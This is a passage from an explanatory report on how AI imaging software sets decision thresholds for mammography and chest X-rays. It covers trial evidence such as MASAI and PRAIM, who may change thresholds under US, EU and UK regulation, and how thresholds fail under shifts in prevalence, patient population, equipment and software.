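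Two European products also act alone on the clear cases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays that it finds free of abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses images of skin lesions and can be set up to discharge patients whose lesions it classes as benign. Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. The company first runs the software on the hospital's past X-rays, then people check its reports on new ones, and finally the software reports alone. The hospital can therefore at least see what share of its X-rays the software would take over.

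### Defaults a hospital can't adjust

Most imaging software leaves the final decision to a doctor, but its maker may still control when it raises an alarm. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara, using CT scans of the same patients to confirm the findings. The researchers ran both products at the makers' default thresholds and could not recalibrate them for the hospital, because probability scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both.

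The two sets of defaults gave very different results. The table counts patients, and only abnormalities that were visible on the X-ray.

| Finding | Sensitivity, product A | Sensitivity, product B | Specificity, product A | Specificity, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 76.9% | 46.3% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 91.3% | 60.5% | 87.1% | 95.5% |

Product A finds more nodules than product B and raises more false alarms. The products could differ in quality, or they could be equally good but have different thresholds. Anyone with the products' scores could check by lowering B's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as A, then comparing how many nodules each found. Without the scores, a hospital can't tell whether B is worse at recognising nodules or just has a higher threshold.

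For pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), only 4% of product B's alerts were correct at its default threshold, compared with 38% of product A's. Product B therefore gave about 24 false alarms for every correct alert. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 real cases, but a hospital with that many false alarms would probably want a higher threshold. If the maker doesn't offer one, the hospital can buy a different product or put up with the alerts. The study would not help it choose a product, because the team could not disclose the makers' names.

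### Transpara's changing settings

Different people have controlled the several thresholds in Transpara, the mammography program used in the Córdoba trial. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) used version 1.5 in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* That version scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marked those above a threshold that the user set in advance, with 60 as the default. A clinic could raise the threshold if it found the marks distracting, or lower it if it was worried about missed cancers.

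The same version also scored each examination from 1 to 10 and had three preset thresholds for calling women back. Scores of 9.01, 9.67 and 9.92 corresponded to call-back rates of about 10%, 4% and 1%. The team applied these thresholds to the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening examination. They counted a cancer as potentially detectable only if radiologists could see at least faint signs of it in hindsight and the software had marked the right place.

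| Line for calling back | Approximate call-back rate | Interval cancers potentially caught, of 429 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.01 | 10% | 83 |
| 9.67 | 4% | 48 |
| 9.92 | 1% | 20 |

A screening programme could use a table like this to choose its own threshold. The Swedish programme was calling back about 3% of women at the time, and the researchers considered 10% unacceptably high.

In later studies, the maker set the main categories. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes vendor-defined bands of low risk (up to 42), intermediate risk (43 to 74) and elevated risk (75 to 98). The maker expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in these bands, respectively, which can help a clinic decide how to treat each one. But a clinic might not be able to draw its own line inside the low band. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence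 Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, which used version 1.7.1, no exact scores were available for lesions at or below 42, so the researchers had to score all of these lesions as zero.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a German team used the closely related version 1.7.3 without recalibrating it. In that version, any region that scored 60 or more gave the whole examination the top score of 10. The software's threshold for its highest risk category was now the same number as the user's old default for drawing a mark.

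### Lunit's threshold of 40

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found that a threshold for marks and alerts can change what radiologists decide, even though a radiologist reads every mammogram whatever its score. The study used Insight MMG, a program from the South Korean company Lunit that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, and counted scores of 40 or more as positive. It took this threshold from an earlier study, whose researchers had chosen it to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening.

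Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without the software and at least six weeks later with it. They were not told how many of the women had cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without the software | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with the software | 75% | 86% |
| The software alone, at 40 | 69% | 96% |

When the radiologists could see the software's results, they moved towards its operating point. They raised 71 fewer false alarms and missed 23 more cancers. With the software, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it.

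Half of the women in the study had cancer, which never happens in a screening programme, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. The threshold was also meant for a setting where cancer is rare and false alarms matter more. In the same women's original screening, radiologists had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of only 61%, so the software moved the study's readers closer to normal screening behaviour. Whether that is an improvement depends on the setting. Either way, the researchers who chose the threshold of 40 in the earlier study had some influence over which women these radiologists would call back, even though the radiologists made the final decision.

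### MASAI

In the MASAI trial, ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, supplied a ranking of mammograms, and the trial team decided how to use it. The company had calibrated the ten-point scale so that about a tenth of screening mammograms received each score. A score of 10 therefore means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. Only the high-risk group had a second reader, and radiologists who read alone needed more than two years' experience. In earlier studies of the same version of the AI system, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, so a second reading for that group alone would cover most of them.

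The team set two more thresholds. To limit distractions, the software displayed its marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The team also flagged the most suspicious 1% of mammograms and told radiologists to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They set the threshold for that 1% at 9.8, based on the scores in their own screening population. The preset threshold for the same share in version 1.5 had been 9.92.

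Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the final results.

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
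|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The arrangement cut readings by 44% and found more cancers, with no significant rise in call-backs. This is the best evidence so far for any threshold in this section, because the study assigned women to the arrangements at random and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

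The trial team set its own threshold for acceptable results in advance, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers given the reading that the software would save. At the control group's rate and with the savings the trial achieved, that limit would have meant accepting one additional interval cancer for roughly every 2,600 readings saved. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore met the 20% limit, but it would have failed a limit of 10%.

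The trial also had a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined. The lowest acceptable detection rate was 3 cancers per 1,000 women, about 40% below the 5.1 that Lång and colleagues found in the control group at that point. The software group reached 6.1, so the low minimum made no difference.

MASAI tested one arrangement as a whole, including the marks and the instruction about the top 1%, so it can't show whether a second reading for scores of 9 would have found more cancers, or whether a threshold of 9.5 would have saved more work without worsening results. Other trials don't provide this evidence because they used AI differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and AI-STREAM, in which it assisted a single radiologist in Korea. The review calculates a combined result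 for the three trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

### PRAIM

The German PRAIM study used thresholds tied to target shares of mammograms. Its software, Vara MG from the Berlin company Vara, has an internal score that runs from 0 to 1. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe two thresholds based on earlier German screening data. The lower one was meant to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal, and the upper one to pick out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram in the safety-net group to be clear, the software displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

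Vara employees co-authored the paper, and the company monitored the software's predictions while the study ran. It also updated the underlying models three times. The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, and 1.5% triggered the safety net, both close to their targets.

The study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and at least one of the two readers did so for 260,739 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The call-back rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer.

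Letting radiologists choose which software to use made the comparison less reliable than MASAI's. Some used Vara's program to get quickly through the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. The result held up in several checks, but there could still be an unmeasured difference between the groups.

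Radiologists in the study still read the mammograms tagged "normal", so the tag didn't defer anything. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if radiologists hadn't read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists' reading would fall by 56.7% and call-backs by 15.0%, and cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software. Radiologists had found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged mammograms, so very few would be missed.

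That count may be too low. It includes only cancers that radiologists found, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram compared with 30 on an unclassified one. In the group read with Vara's program, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms, or about one in 7,700. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. Mostly the same radiologists read both groups, but the numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that radiologists look less carefully at a mammogram once software has labelled it normal. Counting interval cancers among women with tagged mammograms would help settle this, and the researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to do so.

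## What do medical regulators let each party decide?

Suppose a hospital uses software that clears chest X-rays scoring below 10 and passes the rest to radiologists. The maker expected the software to pass on about 60% of X-rays, but at this hospital it passes on 80%. The hospital checks 1,000 of its past X-rays, 200 of which show an abnormality. At the current threshold, the software passes on 800 and clears two abnormal ones. With a threshold of 15, it would pass on 600 and clear six abnormal ones. The hospital decides that passing on 200 fewer X-rays is worth clearing four more abnormal ones, and wants to raise the threshold to 15.

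Whether a hospital may change an AI system's deferral threshold depends mostly on the maker. If the maker built in a choice of thresholds and tested them, a hospital in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom can generally choose among them. If the maker locked the threshold, the hospital has to ask the maker to change it, and the maker may need permission first. A hospital that changes a locked threshold itself may take on a manufacturer's legal duties, a risk that is clearest in the EU.

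An individual radiologist usually can't change the threshold, but in all three places can disagree with the software about a particular patient. This does little to prevent missed abnormalities, because radiologists don't normally see the X-rays that the software clears.

### Thresholds that a hospital can adjust

The most detailed official advice on adjustable thresholds is in guidance on AI-enabled devices that the FDA published for comment in January 2025 and that is still a draft. The FDA asks makers to describe every setting that users can change, such as alert thresholds. The maker should state who may change the setting (a clinician, an administrator or even a patient), what training that person needs, and whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. If the maker offers several ready-made operating points, it should tell the FDA how well the device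 performs at each and how it selected them.

Hospitals would get some of this information in the product's labelling. The draft asks makers to explain when a hospital can change the operating point and when a different one would be appropriate. Staff should also be able to tell which operating point is in use, because in a large network a radiologist may not know that an administrator has changed it.

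The labelling should give the device's performance at each operating point, including for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age and sex. The hospital in the example could then look up the sensitivity at an operating point of 15 before switching. But that figure would come from the maker's test patients, so the hospital would still need to check it on its own patients. The FDA does not ask makers to explain in the labelling why they chose a particular default.

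None of this is binding, because the guidance is still a draft and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

### Locked thresholds and change control plans

An American maker that wants to change a locked threshold first has to decide whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it could, the maker generally has to make a new submission to the FDA. A change to a threshold that determines which X-rays nobody reads seems very likely to meet this test.

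A 2022 law lets the maker get permission for future changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without asking again. FDA staff said in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, that these plans are optional. A maker needs a new submission to add a plan to a product it already sells.

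According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts. For the hospital in the example, they might look like this:

- The *description of modifications* lets the maker raise the threshold from 10 to as much as 15 at hospitals where more than 70% of X-rays go to a radiologist.
- The *modification protocol* specifies which X-rays the maker will test the new threshold on, how it will establish the correct diagnoses, and what result counts as a pass.
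- The *impact assessment* weighs the additional missed abnormalities against the benefits, and explains how the tests keep the risk under control.

If the new threshold fails the test and the maker can't fix the cause, the maker has to record the failure and keep the old threshold.

The FDA explicitly allows plans to include changes at individual sites, which it calls local adaptations. The maker must state which local conditions would justify one. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a company that makes software for recommending ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites that treat them. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and plans can still cover site-specific changes, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Agency staff particularly encourage makers to discuss such changes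 with them before applying.

However, none of the FDA's six examples is a simple change of threshold. In the closest, the maker of a patient monitor retrains its model to reduce false alarms, then has to show that they have fallen significantly and that sensitivity is still within an agreed margin of the original. Retraining can reduce false alarms without missing more patients, but raising the threshold usually can't. Since the FDA wants planned changes to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, a maker that wanted to raise the threshold would have to persuade it in advance that some loss of sensitivity is acceptable. The maker and the FDA would then have made the main value judgment before the hospital asked for anything.

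A site-specific change can also be difficult to test. In the example, moving the threshold from 10 to 15 lowers sensitivity from 99% to 97%. If the plan allows a loss of up to three percentage points, this two-point loss seems to meet the limit, but it rests on only four additional misses among 200 abnormal X-rays. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.5 to 5 points, so the maker couldn't rule out a loss greater than three. With 40 additional misses among 2,000 abnormal X-rays, the upper end would be about 2.7 points and the change would pass. A small hospital might take years to collect 2,000 abnormal X-rays.

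Makers also have to follow their plans exactly. In another version of the ventilator example, the company makes a change that is in its plan but needs a new submission because it establishes the correct answers by a different method from the one it had promised. A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

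All these rules apply to manufacturers. A hospital can't use a change control plan on its own initiative or make the manufacturer write one. The law is less clear about an American hospital that alters a locked threshold itself. Federal law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device as they see fit for their own patients, and FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their practice. It is doubtful that this would protect a hospital that changed the setting for its entire radiology department. Liability for harm to a patient would be a separate matter.

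### Software that the FDA doesn't review

Some clinical software isn't legally a medical device in the United States, so the FDA does not review its threshold. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. That guidance replaced a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had accused the earlier version of adding conditions that were not in the law.

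Two of the conditions Congress set are especially relevant to thresholds. The first is that the software can't analyse medical images, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which rules out the chest X-ray program in the example and all the mammography products. The second is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. A program that clears cases without anyone looking at them could hardly meet the second condition.

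The exemption is therefore more useful for alerts than for deferral. A program that reads a patient's health record and suggests a diagnosis to the doctor might qualify if the doctor can see and judge the reasons. A hospital could then raise the alert threshold without involving the FDA, if its software and supplier contract allow it. But an exempt alert can still have a bad threshold, and the doctor gets nothing to review when a patient's score falls just short of it.

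Separate federal rules cover predictive tools supplied with health-record software, whether or not they are medical devices. Companies that include such tools in certified health-record systems must give users technical information about them, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The required items, many of which appear in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), include the tool's output, its intended use, the uses to avoid, and a description of the data behind it. The threshold is not a listed item, so a hospital could receive complete documentation for an alert without learning the score that triggers it.

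Even these duties may soon disappear. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, has proposed removing what it calls the AI "model card" requirements. ONC argues that the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In response, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

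### The European Union

In the EU, the chest X-ray software will eventually have to comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation already applies. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 set the new date. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had wanted a single route to compliance through the existing device rules, but lawmakers exempted industrial AI and not medical technology, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

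Under the Medical Device Regulation, an independent certifier called a *notified body* assesses most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The maker generally needs the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect safety or performance, so it would probably need approval to change the deferral threshold.

The hospital would have much more work to do if it made the change itself. Under Article 16 of the Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The hospital would need its own technical documentation and clinical evidence, and normally its own certificate. Few hospitals would do this to save reading time. Choosing another threshold within the range the maker certified should not count as this kind of modification.

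Under Article 5(5), a hospital may make a device for use on its own patients without a certificate from a notified body, as long as it works under a quality management system, publishes a declaration about the device and reviews how well the device performs in use. It can't pass the device on to another legal entity, and the device still has to meet the Regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also justify in its documentation that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance.

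The hospital in the example would struggle to meet that last condition. The product on the market works, and the hospital complains that it creates too much work for radiologists. A hospital would have a stronger case if its patients differed greatly from the maker's test population, or if the backlog were delaying diagnoses. It would still have to show that the altered software was safe, possibly without access to the maker's technical files.

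The AI Act will add duties for both sides. Article 13 requires the maker, which the Act calls the *provider*, to give the hospital instructions covering the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and any changes the maker planned in advance. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the maker has to declare that level and the metrics it used. A maker could meet the declaration duty by reporting sensitivity and specificity without stating the threshold that produced them.

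Article 26 requires the hospital, as the *deployer*, to use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. If the instructions specify a threshold of 10, the hospital has to use 10. If it has reason to think that following the instructions puts patients at risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the system. The Act therefore lets the hospital switch the software off but not adjust it.

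Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the maker's duties. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A hospital could move the threshold from 10 to 15 without becoming the provider if the maker had assessed every threshold from 5 to 20. If the maker had assessed only 10, the same change would probably be substantial, because the declared accuracy would no longer be correct.

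Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses the grace period for products already on sale when the new rules start to apply. The high-risk requirements will apply to these products only if their design later changes significantly. It isn't clear whether a new threshold would count as a significant change, so a cautious maker might leave an old product's threshold alone even if a different one would be better for hospitals.

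### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, device makers follow the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI and have no specific rule about thresholds. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.) Makers have to show that their devices are safe and perform as intended, and an outside body checks this for higher-risk products. The maker of the chest X-ray software would therefore again have to assess the new threshold before supplying it.

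British hospitals have somewhat more freedom than those in the EU. The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns hospitals that modifying a device may count as manufacturing a new one. But the 2002 regulations generally don't cover a device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients, and the hospital doesn't have to show that no equivalent product exists. A British hospital with the technical means to change the threshold might therefore not need a new certificate to do so. It would still be responsible for the result, and in England it would also have to consider the clinical risks under the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software.

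The MHRA has been testing how well its rules suit AI by working with developers on real products in a programme called the AI Airlock. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including software for taking clinical notes. One finding was that the pass marks in change control plans should be clinically relevant. For software that detects abnormalities, this would mean basing the permitted loss of sensitivity on the harm a missed abnormality does to patients, not just on statistical convenience.

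The programme also found that AI devices need adequate human oversight, and that some, particularly those based on language models, can drift beyond their intended purpose without safeguards. These findings give hospitals no new powers, since the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* is not formal guidance. The findings have gone to a national commission advising the MHRA on how to change its rules. In 2023, the MHRA agreed principles for change control plans with its American and Canadian counterparts, but these aren't binding either.

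### Which rules require disclosure or justification

A hospital can do little about a threshold without knowing what it is or why the maker chose it. The table shows what each set of rules requires makers to tell hospitals and whether makers must justify their choice to anyone.

| Rules | Status | Must the maker disclose the threshold to the hospital? | Must the maker justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
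| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | If adjustable, staff should be able to see the current operating point and the performance at each | Yes, to the FDA, for ready-made operating points |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | No, but labelling should describe changes made and current performance | The FDA may ask for the clinical reasoning behind the pass mark for a change |
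| US exemption for decision support | Law | No, but clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation | No |
| US rules for health-record software | In force in August 2026, with removal proposed | No | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | No, but instructions must include performance | Not specifically, but benefits must outweigh risks |
| EU AI Act | Applies to devices from August 2028 | No, but instructions must include accuracy | Technical files must explain key design choices, but these are for the authorities |
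| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | In force | No | Not specifically, but the device must be safe and perform as intended |

None of the binding rules in the table expressly requires a maker to tell a hospital the threshold. The AI Act comes closest to requiring the maker to justify it, because a threshold that decides which X-rays go unread is surely a key design choice. But the maker has to put the explanation in a file that the hospital has no general right to see.

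Knowing only the threshold wouldn't help the hospital much, because it couldn't tell from a threshold of 10 what would happen at 15. For that it needs the software's performance at several thresholds, such as the three call-back thresholds that researchers compared for Transpara in Sweden, or access to the scores to calculate this itself. Only the FDA, in its draft, asks makers for anything similar, and only for the operating points they choose to offer.

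## Why does a threshold fail when it moves to a new site?

In the chest X-ray example, the software passed on 80% of the hospital's X-rays instead of the 60% its maker expected. The hospital's X-rays scored higher than the maker's, so more of them were above the threshold of 10.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was validated on and the data it is used on. It can spoil the ranking, so that sick patients no longer tend to score higher than healthy ones. It can also change the scores without changing the ranking, which puts the old threshold in the wrong place. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect). A good AUC doesn't show that a threshold is still right, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every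 score at a new hospital were twice as high, the AUC would be the same, but a threshold of 10 would do what a threshold of 5 did before.

### A different share of sick patients

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two clinics, but 10% of patients are ill at the first and 2% at the second. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each clinic.

| | 10% ill | 2% ill |
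|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 16% |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The system separates ill from healthy patients equally well at both clinics, but fewer patients are ill at the second, so a flagged patient there is much less likely to be ill and a cleared patient is more likely to be healthy. Moving to a healthier population therefore mostly makes alerts less reliable, while moving to a sicker one raises the accepted-case error rate of software that clears patients by itself.

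The scores also stop being true probabilities, but a clinic can correct them. If p is the score, π the share of ill patients where the maker calibrated it, and π′ the share at the new clinic, the corrected probability is

p′ = p × (π′/π) / [p × (π′/π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

For a score of 0.10 calibrated at the first clinic, the numerator is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. The same score therefore corresponds to a 2% risk at the second clinic.

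A doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm would flag patients whose risk is above 10%. At the second clinic, the doctor could correct the scores and keep the threshold at 0.10, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to about 0.38. If the doctor did neither, the software would flag patients with a risk as low as 2%, as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

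Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction based on the same idea on 30 medical imaging tasks. They varied the ratio between diagnoses from 1:1 to 10:1. As the mix moved further from that of the development data, the uncorrected scores matched the observed frequencies less well, and thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. Correcting for the new mix kept the scores close to calibrated and reduced the loss from wrong decisions by an average of 25%. The correction needed only an estimate of how common each diagnosis was at the new site, and it still worked when that estimate was slightly off. Few researchers seem to make such a correction, as Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

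Correcting for prevalence works only if the disease looks the same at both sites. It may not if the second clinic sees fewer ill patients because it sees them earlier, when the signs are fainter. Sensitivity would then fall too, and a formula based on prevalence alone would not account for the drop.

When a disease is very rare, even a well-placed threshold may not be good enough. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancerous changes in images of the gullet. About 5% of the training images showed such changes, but the organisers judged the 11 teams at a ratio of one abnormal image to 100 normal ones, as in routine check-ups. Several entries ranked the images well, but most still produced flags that were usually wrong when set to catch 90% of the abnormal images. At that ratio,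 software needs a specificity above 99% for even half of its flags to be right.

### Different patients

The new hospital may also see older patients, or more patients with other illnesses. If the scores are still accurate probabilities for every kind of patient, a threshold based only on the harm of each error is still correct, and only the workload changes. A threshold chosen to match the radiologists' detection rate, or to flag a fixed share of patients, may have to change.

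Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured the effect of setting a threshold on the wrong population. They tested three AI systems on past mammograms from three Swedish regions, setting each system's threshold to detect as many cancers as two radiologists had. They then reset the threshold using a deliberately unrepresentative group and applied it to the women the system was meant for. The table shows the change compared with a threshold set on a representative group, with the range across the three systems.

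| Group used to set the threshold | Group it was applied to | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40 to 49 | All women | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| All except women with the densest breasts | All women | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |
| Images from Philips machines | Images from GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Images from GE machines | Images from Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

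All three systems were less accurate for women in their forties than for women over 70. They presumably needed a lower threshold to match the radiologists in the younger group, and that threshold flagged far too many healthy women in the full population.

Leaving out the women with the densest breasts did not significantly change the AUC, because there were so few of them, but it shifted the scores enough to raise false positives by about 30%. A hospital that checked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem.

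### Different equipment

The make of the mammography machine had the largest effect in the Swedish simulation. With one AI system, a threshold set on GE images produced more than five times as many false positives on Philips images as one set on Philips images. Even the two regions that both used GE machines differed significantly, possibly because they had different machine models, software and settings.

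Blum and colleagues, in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a similar problem in a single Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 past mammograms from three kinds of machine. The best single threshold by Youden's index was 23. They then found the best threshold for each kind of machine.

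| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With separate thresholds, the software flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6%, and caught two more of the 115 cancers that screening had found. Separate thresholds did not solve the problem on the Philips machine. With a threshold of 23, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on that machine's images, and with a threshold of 16 it still missed eight. Lowering the threshold further would have caught more of these cancers but caused more false alarms. Blum and colleagues conclude that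 a programme may have to stop using the software on such a machine.

An executive at the maker, iCAD, told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which might explain the result. The product's licence still covered the Philips machine, and the screening programme did not initially know that the scores differed. A machine's make alone is a poor predictor of how well an AI system will perform, since all three systems in the Swedish simulation did better on Philips images than on GE ones.

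The exact Swiss thresholds are uncertain. The study had only 130 cancers, 35 of them on the Philips machine, which was too few to test the thresholds on separate mammograms. A threshold usually performs slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Separate thresholds also make the scores harder to interpret, because the same radiologist may read mammograms from both machines in one morning, and a score of 20 is above the threshold on the Philips machine but well below it on the Siemens one.

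### Software updates

A threshold can fail without moving to a new site if somebody updates the mammography machine. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance in breast cancer* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports this from a test of Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on past examinations of 55,916 women from the regional screening service in Grampian, Scotland. All five of the service's mammography machines were the same make and model, which was newer than the Hologic model Kheiron had used to calibrate Mia.

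Mia ranked the mammograms very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the threshold of 0.1117 preset by its maker, Kheiron, it would have called back 48.3% of the women. The screening service had called back 5.0%. Kheiron used 16,204 of the examinations to set a new threshold of 0.2938. De Vries and colleagues then noticed that the call-back rate jumped at four of the mammography machines, on a different date for each, although Mia had not changed. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

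Mia's monthly call-back rate ranged from 8% to 13% before the update and from 24% to 39% afterwards. The radiologists were about as accurate as before, so no one would have noticed the change from their results.

Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. On the 45,444 examinations not used to set them, the call-back rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 screen-detected cancers, 277 instead of about 298. Most screening programmes would probably accept this trade-off of roughly one fewer cancer flagged for every 760 call-backs avoided. The 13.0% rate was still above the UK's limit of 9% for two readers working together, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside a human reader.

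A large image collection can contain many such versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* counts at least nine combinations of Hologic machine and software in its collection of about 40,000 mammography studies. A threshold fitted to all of them together might suit none of them well.

A software update can shift a model's scores even when it improves how well the model ranks cases. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ultrasound software that measures how stiff a breast lump is. The average reading for the same 385 lumps rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second with the new version. Two models built on the old readings ranked the lumps better with the new ones, and a third ranked them worse. The study did not test fixed thresholds, but a cut-off based on the old readings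 would flag many more lumps after a rise of about 60%.

### Different recording of outcomes

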